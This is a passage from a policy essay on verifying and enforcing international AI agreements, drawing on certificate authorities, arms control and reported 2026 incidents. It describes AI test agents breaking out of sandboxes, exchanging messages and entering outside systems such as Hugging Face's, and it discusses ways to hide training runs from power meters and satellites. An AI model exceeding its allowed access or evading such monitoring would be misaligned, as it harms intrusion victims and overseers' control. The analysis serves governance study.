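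Entrust's conduct was less dangerous. In March 2024 it learned that it had issued over 26,000 certificates without a required piece of information. Industry rules gave it five days to cancel them, but Entrust delayed because canceling would disrupt its customers. Volunteers and competitors questioned it for weeks on Mozilla's public forum. Google then decided that over six years Entrust had too often broken its promises to improve.

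| Authority | Public discovery | Google announces its plan | Chrome's distrust takes full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | August 28, 2011 | August 29, 2011 (1 day) | Within days |
| Symantec | January 19, 2017, for the final batch | July 2017 (6 months) | October 2018 (21 months) |
| Entrust | March 2024 | June 27, 2024 (under 4 months) | November 12, 2024, for new certificates only (8 months) |

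DigiNotar's case was the most urgent, since someone was already using its certificates to spy on people. But size also mattered, because dropping Symantec overnight would have blocked a large share of the web, and users might have blamed the browser and switched to another. An authority with enough customers can therefore expect more patience from browsers than a small one. If a few AI systems handled a third of all payments, banks would find it just as hard to refuse them suddenly.

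Public logs also help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, improperly issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a popular service. The certificates were in the logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare had missed them even though it offers its customers a log-monitoring service. Among the major browser makers, only Microsoft trusted Fina, so the damage was probably small.

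### What the rivals had to share

Among the three cases, the arms treaties had the least central control. The United States and Russia still needed a detailed rulebook, partly to decide how to count warheads. They counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry as many as 20. They also needed common databases and a permanent channel for notifications. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, calls the joint commission "all-important" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. But the commission consisted of the two parties, so it could settle a dispute only if they agreed. When Russia stopped attending, no other body could order Russia to let inspectors in.

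The FATF is more centralized than the phrase "peer review" implies. Its evaluators come from many governments, and thousands of banks decide separately whether to pull out of a listed country. But they all work from the same rulebook and list, and one committee of governments controls both. If every government published its own list, banks would have to decide which to trust, and a listed country could seek a more lenient evaluator.

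In the certificate system, anyone can look for misconduct. An Iranian internet user, a small business owner and volunteers on a forum helped to expose companies much more powerful than themselves. But very few people can act on what they find. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft maintain the lists of trusted authorities that nearly all browsers use, and Chrome alone accounts for about two-thirds of browsing. Browser makers and certificate authorities vote on common rules, but the browser makers do not have to accept the result. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit anyway the next year, and the authorities had to comply because their customers wanted their websites to work on iPhones.

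Brin's arena would need the same three things. Harrow's drought insurance could be checked only because there was a public rain gauge, and other banks would learn of its fraud only if they all read the same record of complaints. Engineers could build that record much like a certificate log, with copies run by several organizations so that none could quietly delete an entry. They would have more trouble finding an equivalent to the browser makers. Google knew at once that it had not ordered the false certificate for its own address, whereas someone would have to examine hundreds of insurance policies to decide whether Harrow had cheated. Whoever did that would also need to keep a list of trusted AI systems that everyone else was willing to follow.

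## Which model could be set up and enforced

Breaking an agreement is a bad bet if the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss is greater than the gain. Suppose a company would gain 10 units of value from a secret training run and lose 50 if it were caught. It would lose on average if the chance of detection were above 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent.

This assumes that someone punishes every detected violation. If other governments act on only half of them, the chance of detection has to be above 40 percent to deter the company. If they act on one in five, the company breaks even on a violation that is certain to be detected. Inspectors had this problem in Syria, where they exposed the government's violations but Russia shielded it from punishment.

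The gain matters just as much. If a government thinks a secret superintelligence is worth 60, a loss of 50 will not deter it, even if it is sure to get caught. But if inspectors catch it early enough to stop the training run, it also loses the gain, so a chance of early detection above 60 ÷ 110, or about 55 percent, would be enough to deter it.

A central agency deters violations mainly by making detection more likely, since its inspectors have the right to enter places that outsiders cannot see. Belfield's chip agreement increases the penalty, since a violator would lose access to further advanced chips. Brin's arena rewards rivals for detecting violations and relies on customers to punish offenders by refusing to deal with them. Mutual assured AI malfunction mostly reduces what a state can expect to gain from its project, because a state that expects sabotage cannot count on finishing it.

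### Where the chips are

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that governments may not negotiate an agreement unless they expect to be able to check compliance. MIRI says that for an agreement on AI development, it helps to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do.

Large data centers are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for the biggest sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

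Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data center in satellite images. In one test, a program that searched these images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The last column below is calculated by assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as Northlight's chips did.

| Chips (Nvidia H100s or equivalent) | Power | Cooling that shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
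|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air-conditioning on a shipping container | 79 years |

At Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, then, training at a site small enough to escape satellites would take too long to be much use. But Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. A site with 1,000 chips could reach that in 29 days, so inspectors would have to find sites that look like hotels. Miotti and Aguirre would each set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than the treaty's, which would be much easier to enforce but would also permit much more capable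 models.

A government could hide a larger site, for example by putting it inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 chips could cross Belfield's threshold in a month.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they use. With a registry like Belfield's, a country could hide only the aging chips it already had.

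### What the chips are doing

During training, chips pause their calculations about once a second to exchange results, and the data center's power use rises and falls in step. The pattern is less regular when chips are answering users' questions.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an inspector could detect this rhythm with a simple meter, outside the operator's control, on the site's incoming power cable. In simulations, their method recognized at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. This hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments,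 hiding the training this way also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

A meter like this would raise the chance of detection and reduce the gain from cheating. With an 87 percent chance of detection and a loss of 50, a company would need to gain more than 43 for cheating to be worth the risk. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and some other kinds of work have a similar rhythm and would set off false alarms.

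Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing a site has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports, from measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, that an operator could hide extra computing equal to at least 41 percent of the site's declared capacity. In the worst case the figure was 116 percent, so the readings ruled out nothing. Inspectors who could rerun the declared work under controlled conditions might cut the amount that could be hidden to 5.9 percent. At a site with 100,000 chips, hiding 41 percent would reach Belfield's threshold in about ten weeks, while hiding 5.9 percent would take 16 months.

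Inspectors could also check a company's account of its work against a record of the data entering and leaving its data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making this record at the data center's link to the outside world. The method would let two governments that distrust each other's chips rely on the same evidence, but it would not detect computers that the company never declared.

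Chipmakers could build a meter into every chip to count its operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that a built-in meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, a treaty could start relying on these meters between 2032 and the end of 2034.

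Scher and colleagues propose a cruder interim solution. Under their draft treaty, if inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This is easy to verify, but it would be very unpopular with businesses using the chips.

### Is verification practically impossible?

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that calls for a comprehensive ban are understandable, but that verifying one is "practically impossible" from a technical standpoint. Countries may keep their most advanced work secret. The technology has a huge number of users, serves civilian and military purposes, spreads quickly, and can be built into many other systems.

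Most of these reasons apply to finished AI models, and Kozyulin is probably right about those. They are much weaker as objections to limiting the large training runs that Belfield wants to track. Secrecy is the exception, since a military cluster of 10,000 chips might well stay hidden.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a better argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike, and so mixed together, that inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell the two uses apart.

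A power meter avoids part of this problem because it can detect training without revealing anything about the model, including its purpose. Governments could therefore use meters to enforce a limit on all large training runs, but not a ban that applied only to military AI.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies whose members would give military systems distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols to make them easy to distinguish. Companies would join to win government contracts and to avoid losing access to important markets. This could work for weapons that a government sells or displays. It seems less likely to work for secret ones, since a government hiding a military system would leave off the mark.

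### One institution or several

Even if inspectors could verify a limit on training runs, governments would still have to decide who employed them. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade and environmental treaties to examine whether AI needs a single institution. They treat centralization as a matter of degree, with a lot of it in world trade and little in environmental policy.

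They see political power as one advantage of a central institution. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental institutions are weaker and sometimes work against one another. For decades the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

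A single institution is also more efficient. Poor countries and charities cannot afford to send experts to dozens of meetings, and separate institutions would each have to hire their own machine learning specialists, who are scarce.

Central institutions are slow to create. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut in 1947, while 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut in the talks that began in 1986. They can also be brittle. They give lobbyists a single target, they may be unable to change when the problem does, and a conspicuous failure could discourage governments from trying anything better. Cihon and colleagues think good design can reduce the risk, for example by making rules expire unless members renew them.

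Strict rules also put countries off joining. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations weak so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. The United States announced two years later that it would leave anyway. An AI agency would face the same choice between strict rules and wide membership, because the countries with the most advanced AI have the most to lose from strict rules.

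Cihon and colleagues are less sure about forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever institution suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialized UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines got a ban by leaving slow official talks and starting a separate treaty.

Coordination could also favor either model. A single institution is less likely to issue contradictory rules, but separate institutions sometimes learn to work together. The WTO itself grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many smaller deals, although this took decades.

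Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of an institution matters most. A good central institution with a limited set of related tasks could be valuable, but a bad one that governments could not get rid of might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being and recommended watching whether institutions contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps. A companion article, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same analysis to machines that could outperform people at every task and makes the same recommendations.

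The WTO's appeals court, one of their main examples of a powerful institution, now better illustrates how brittle such an institution can be. It lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing to a court that cannot hear it. A central AI agency would be exposed to the same tactic if a powerful member could block appointments.

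### What governments have set up since

Cihon and colleagues were right that AI governance would stay fragmented. The UN's scientific panel and yearly Global Dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, include almost every country but have very little power. The panel's 40 scientists publish an annual assessment but don't tell governments what to do, and neither body deals with military uses. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have also studied how outsiders could verify a model's training, abilities and safety tests, but they can only advise.

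In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share technology with poorer countries. It might give those countries more influence, but it would not carry out inspections.

The United States opposes any central agency with real power. In September 2026, as several world leaders called for AI companies to slow down, President Trump used his UN speech to promote "super intelligence" as the new name for AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, then warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules (EconoTimes,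 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Washington is willing to talk to Beijing directly. The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 but then none for more than two years, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

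*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily Online, 2026) covers the AI agreement in only three sentences. The White House said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Neither government has said what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). If a Chinese company's agents broke out of a test and attacked an American bank, Beijing could decide that it did not have to report the attack.

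The channel could still be useful. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that a way to share observations and jointly monitor safety incidents would be an important starting point. Neither government has to trust the other to want a warning when something dangerous is spreading. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in the long-running unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts likewise says those talks rest on "mutual interest" instead of trust.

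In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports only a more general statement from Xi that the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

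Nobody could verify this promise from outside, because a missile launch looks the same whether a person or a machine ordered it. That may not matter much in peacetime, because neither leader wants a machine to start a war by mistake, so neither has much to gain from cheating. They would be more tempted to break the promise during a war, when the side that let machines decide could react faster.

The US–China talks also complicate the choice between strict rules and wide membership. UN bodies have many members and weak powers, as Cihon and colleagues would expect, but a deal between two countries has not produced strong powers either. A small membership may make strict rules easier to negotiate, but the members still have to want strict rules.

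### Enforcement by rivals

Adversarial accountability is easier to set up, because nobody needs a treaty to start watching a rival. But rivals see only part of what inspectors could. A government can photograph a data center from space, but it would need permission to attach a power meter. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic could test only each other's public models.

Employees can see much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programs among its methods for this reason. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 200 people work on it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With 20 people the chance is 18 percent, which is slightly too low to deter a company with 10 to gain and 50 to lose. AI could lower the chance of a report by reducing the number of people a large project needs. Whistleblowers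 are also much less likely to come forward in a country that would imprison them.

A rival AI system has the least evidence to work with. Plover caught Harrow only because farmers showed it their rejection letters. Rivals can probably catch misconduct that leaves many victims with documents, but catching other misconduct would require someone with the legal authority to open the records.

Those who are caught also have to suffer a loss. The United States has shown that one country can impose a serious loss on another without a central agency. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, it tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Even with a license, the best Nvidia chip China can buy is the second-tier H200.

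But punishment deters cheating only if a country can avoid it by behaving well, and the United States restricts China's chips because China is a rival. Suppose losing all access to advanced foreign chips would do China 50 units of harm, and the existing limits have already done 35. Washington can threaten only the remaining 15, so to deter a violation worth 10 units to China, it would need a 67 percent chance of detecting it. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behavior. Washington could therefore offer to relax the limits in exchange for inspections. The political mood is against this, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments did not settle their dispute over chips.

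The threat is also getting weaker. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind. As with Belfield's chip agreement, hardly anyone could use the threat against the United States.

Brin expects customers to exclude an offending AI system, but customers who leave Harrow may have to pay more for insurance elsewhere, so some may stay. If Harrow would lose 50 when every customer left, it would lose only about 20 when two-fifths of them did. The chance of detection would then have to be above 50 percent to deter a fraud worth 10. If fewer than a fifth left, even certain detection would not deter it.

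Exclusion would work better if it depended on a few indispensable companies, as it does with website certificates. A cloud provider could shut Harrow down within minutes, and a payment network could stop it from collecting premiums. Either would lose a customer and might face a lawsuit if the accusation was false. They would probably want a court or regulator to rule first, unless the law protected companies that acted on good evidence.

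## How fast each model can adjust

Penalties do less good the later they arrive. Before a new kind of misconduct stops, someone has to notice it, tell those who can act, change the rule if the old one doesn't cover it, and enforce the rule. The delays at each step add up, so detecting a fraud within a second helps little if the new rule takes years.

After Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light in 1991, the IAEA's members took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, which still binds only the countries that accept it. AI can change much faster. When researchers published Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. About 22 months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, which accounts for some of the gain, and a test score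 does not measure danger. A treaty body that began to revise its rules in January 2025 and took as long as the IAEA's members did would finish in 2031.

Brin's claim that human agencies cannot keep up is therefore plausible. But the intervals have different causes, and rivals do not shorten all of them.

### Who noticed in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing entered other organizations' computer systems, which neither company had intended.

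The agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, the best-known victim, on July 11, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and told the public three days later. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company knew by then that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was. OpenAI began investigating after its own security alert on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. Its staff connected the alert to the Hugging Face incident the next day, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

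OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, though they should have been able to do neither. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know that the agents had set up a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and on-call staff decided the test could continue.

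Anthropic looked for similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to, although no competitor had accused it of any. On July 23 it began to review 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

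OpenAI's own review found another case. On June 19, an agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

| Systems entered | Agents got in | First to notice | Developer told the victim | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | By July 21 | July 16 |
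| Three organizations, by Claude models | From April | Anthropic, by July 24 | July 27, for the two it could reach | July 30 |
| Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10 | September 23 |

No regulator noticed any of these incidents first, but outsiders could have seen signs of trouble much sooner. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a website-scanning service and found what appeared to be AI agents at work as early as March 6. They linked some of the later activity to OpenAI. They published their findings in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* on September 23, more than six months after the earliest activity they found.

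The search was quick once people had a reason to look. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an investigation by Asymmetric Security, a forensics company that began work after the Australian news. Within days it had traced OpenAI agents to 55 websites, including the FBI's crime statistics. Most of the data the agents collected was already public. As with the Croatian certificates in public logs, the evidence was available, but nobody had a strong enough reason to read it.

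Outsiders also saw only part of what had happened. Cable and colleagues found a failed attempt on another Australian health agency in June but missed the successful entry into the Medicare portal around the same time. Their follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), found no case of agents obtaining non-public information, though public archives might not reveal one.

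An inspector with access to OpenAI's test records might have noticed the problem in May. But OpenAI's staff had those records too, so the inspector would also have needed better judgment than theirs or less reason to keep the tests running. A public body can also make mistakes. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

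Hugging Face's response to the intrusion gives Brin's argument some support. The company used AI to spot the intrusion among its routine security alerts, and its AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This is good evidence that AI can keep up with AI. But Hugging Face was defending itself and could read its own logs, whereas a rival hoping for a reward would have had neither advantage.

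### From discovery to disclosure

In the Australian case, 96 days passed between the agent's entry and the prime minister's announcement. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the entry and at least 29 more to tell the victim. The Australian government took the remaining 13.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the last part of the episode from emails released to parliament. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). He had a point, but a central agency also adds delay when it treats a warning as routine mail.

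Legal deadlines can shorten this interval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Counting from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident by August 27 under California's deadline and August 15 under New York's.

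But neither law would clearly have required a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face incident arguably fell outside all four. California's emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

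Two weeks later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make companies discover problems sooner. A company that never reviews its test records has nothing to report, while one that reviews them carefully takes on legal duties. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring the reviews. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) wants independent audits to cover testing as well as released products. She describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody recorded it because no rule required it.

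Even when a company reports an incident promptly, the next potential victim may not learn of it. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may redact what they call trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the state will publish its own report on incidents. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank with the state, but it also denies rivals the information they need to hold one another accountable.

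Rivals have a strong incentive to publicize each other's failures quickly, but little to publicize their own. An agency therefore has the advantage when only the offender knows what happened, provided the law covers the incident. When the victim knows, as Hugging Face did, it can tell everyone without waiting for an agency.

### Changing the rule

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compared government to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He argued that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress may take to pass a law. He feared that even governments that had begun to act were at least a year behind.

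Amodei thinks slowness is only part of the problem. Governments have grave powers and should usually use them carefully. Acting early was also risky, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could direct 95 percent of compliance work to things that mattered little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy when it discovers this, but changing a statute is much harder. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping they would produce the evidence for better-targeted rules.

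By June he thought the evidence was strong enough for binding regulation, and he proposed a national regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models above a compute threshold would have to pass outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Either a public agency or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects would run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release.

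An agency like this could update its tests without new legislation each time, if Congress gave it the authority. But Congress would first have to create the agency, which is the slow step Amodei complains about. Control over releases would also have come too late to help Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Amodei's testing and reporting requirements would have helped only if they covered unreleased models, which is why Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover them.

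International rules can change faster than the IAEA's did. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers by making an "adjustment":

1. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.
2. A member proposes a stricter limit, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the next meeting.
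3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN notifies every member. Six months later the new limit binds them all, including any that voted against it.

No parliament has to ratify an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the treaty's rule that such decisions "shall be binding on all Parties". Members agreed on the first adjustments on June 29, 1990, and these took effect on March 7, 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The 1995 adjustments also took about eight months.

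Members have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The original treaty required members only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals. The 1990 adjustments required members to stop producing CFCs by 2000, and the 1992 adjustments brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

The fast procedure applies only to chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members adopted an amendment adding bromochloromethane in December 1999, but it did not take effect until February 2002.

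An AI treaty could copy both procedures. Members could use adjustments to lower Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations as training became more efficient. They would probably need an amendment to cover a dangerous method that used few chips, just as members of the Montreal Protocol need one to cover a new chemical. Governments could agree more easily about CFCs, however, because manufacturers were developing substitutes, whereas a developer told to stop training has nothing comparable to sell.

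Even an adjustment would be slow compared with AI progress. It would take 14 months, with six months' notice and eight months to take effect. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam would rise by 42 points at its recent average pace. A treaty could avoid some of this delay by scheduling changes in advance. For example, the threshold could halve every year unless members voted to stop it.

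Rivals can often act without this delay. A bank doesn't need a treaty amendment to stop dealing with a suspicious AI system, and browser makers set their own conditions for trusting a certificate authority. But these decisions bind only those who need to do business with them.

### Making the change bite

Developers responded fastest in 2026. OpenAI began stopping the relevant tests on July 19, the day of its alert. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review began. Neither company had to persuade anyone else, since each controlled the machines.

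Stopping a test does not necessarily fix the behavior. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards on August 26, but Cable and colleagues found similar agent activity as late as September 16. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that on September 26 OpenAI said its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI had not yet finished its review.

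The courts have been much slower. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, first subpoenaed OpenAI, then sued it in November over the Hugging Face incident, four months after the incident happened, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit might eventually force OpenAI to change or pay, but filing it doesn't require the company to do either.

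A regulator with the power Amodei wants could act within a day, though it might hesitate. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the planes keep flying. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA, which had the power to ground the MAX all along, followed on March 13.

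Several regulators with real authority can therefore be faster than one, because the most worried can move first. This supports overlapping institutions more than it supports Brin's arena, since each of those regulators could give airlines binding orders.

### When the fast answer is wrong

Hugging Face was also wrongly excluded. When it submitted records of the attack to leading commercial AI models for its investigation, the providers' automatic safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face could not wait for the providers to reconsider, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. Having another supplier was more useful than a right of appeal, but Hugging Face would not have had that option if every supplier had followed the same list of banned customers.

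Mistakes between states can be far worse. In early 2003 the United States accused Iraq of rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. On March 7 the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of this. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later, and their own investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the program. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a falsely accused state would have even less chance to answer, because warning it of sabotage would help it protect the data center.

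It can still make sense to act before the evidence is complete. Suppose Harrow, the drought insurer, costs farmers $1 million a day if it is cheating, while a suspension costs it $200,000 a day if it is innocent. Suspending it reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of guilt is above one in six. At that threshold, though, five of every six suspended insurers would be innocent. A ruling within five days would limit each innocent insurer's loss to $1 million. If the ruling took 60 days, the loss would be $12 million, and some would go bankrupt before they could prove their innocence.

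Under US aviation law, when the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there really is an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. In his proposal, Amodei calls for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions but doesn't specify a procedure. Elsewhere in the essay, he suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

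| Who acts | What the accused can do | How soon it could help |
|---|---|---|
| A national regulator on the FAA model | Appeal to a separate board, then to the courts | Days for an emergency review |
| An international agency like the IAEA | Argue its case to the governing board; the standard agreement excludes the board's findings on diversion from arbitration | When the board is willing to reconsider |
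| A rival state | Deny the accusation, or complain to the UN | Probably after the sabotage |
| A company that refuses service | Find another supplier, complain or sue | Minutes with another supplier, but months or years in court |
| Rival AI systems in Brin's arena | Publish a defense under its own verified name | Unclear, because Brin names no appeal body |

Brin's arena could use the aviation timetable. A suspension could expire after five days unless an independent panel confirmed it. Banks could then act on Plover's accusation at once without letting Plover destroy an honest competitor. Within those five days, the panel would need to compel Harrow to hand over its records and then make sense of them. It would also need members whose next job didn't depend on Harrow or Plover.

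## Capture, collusion and who pays the watchers

A panel member who hopes to work for Harrow one day may find its defense persuasive even without a bribe. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit.

### How an agency is captured

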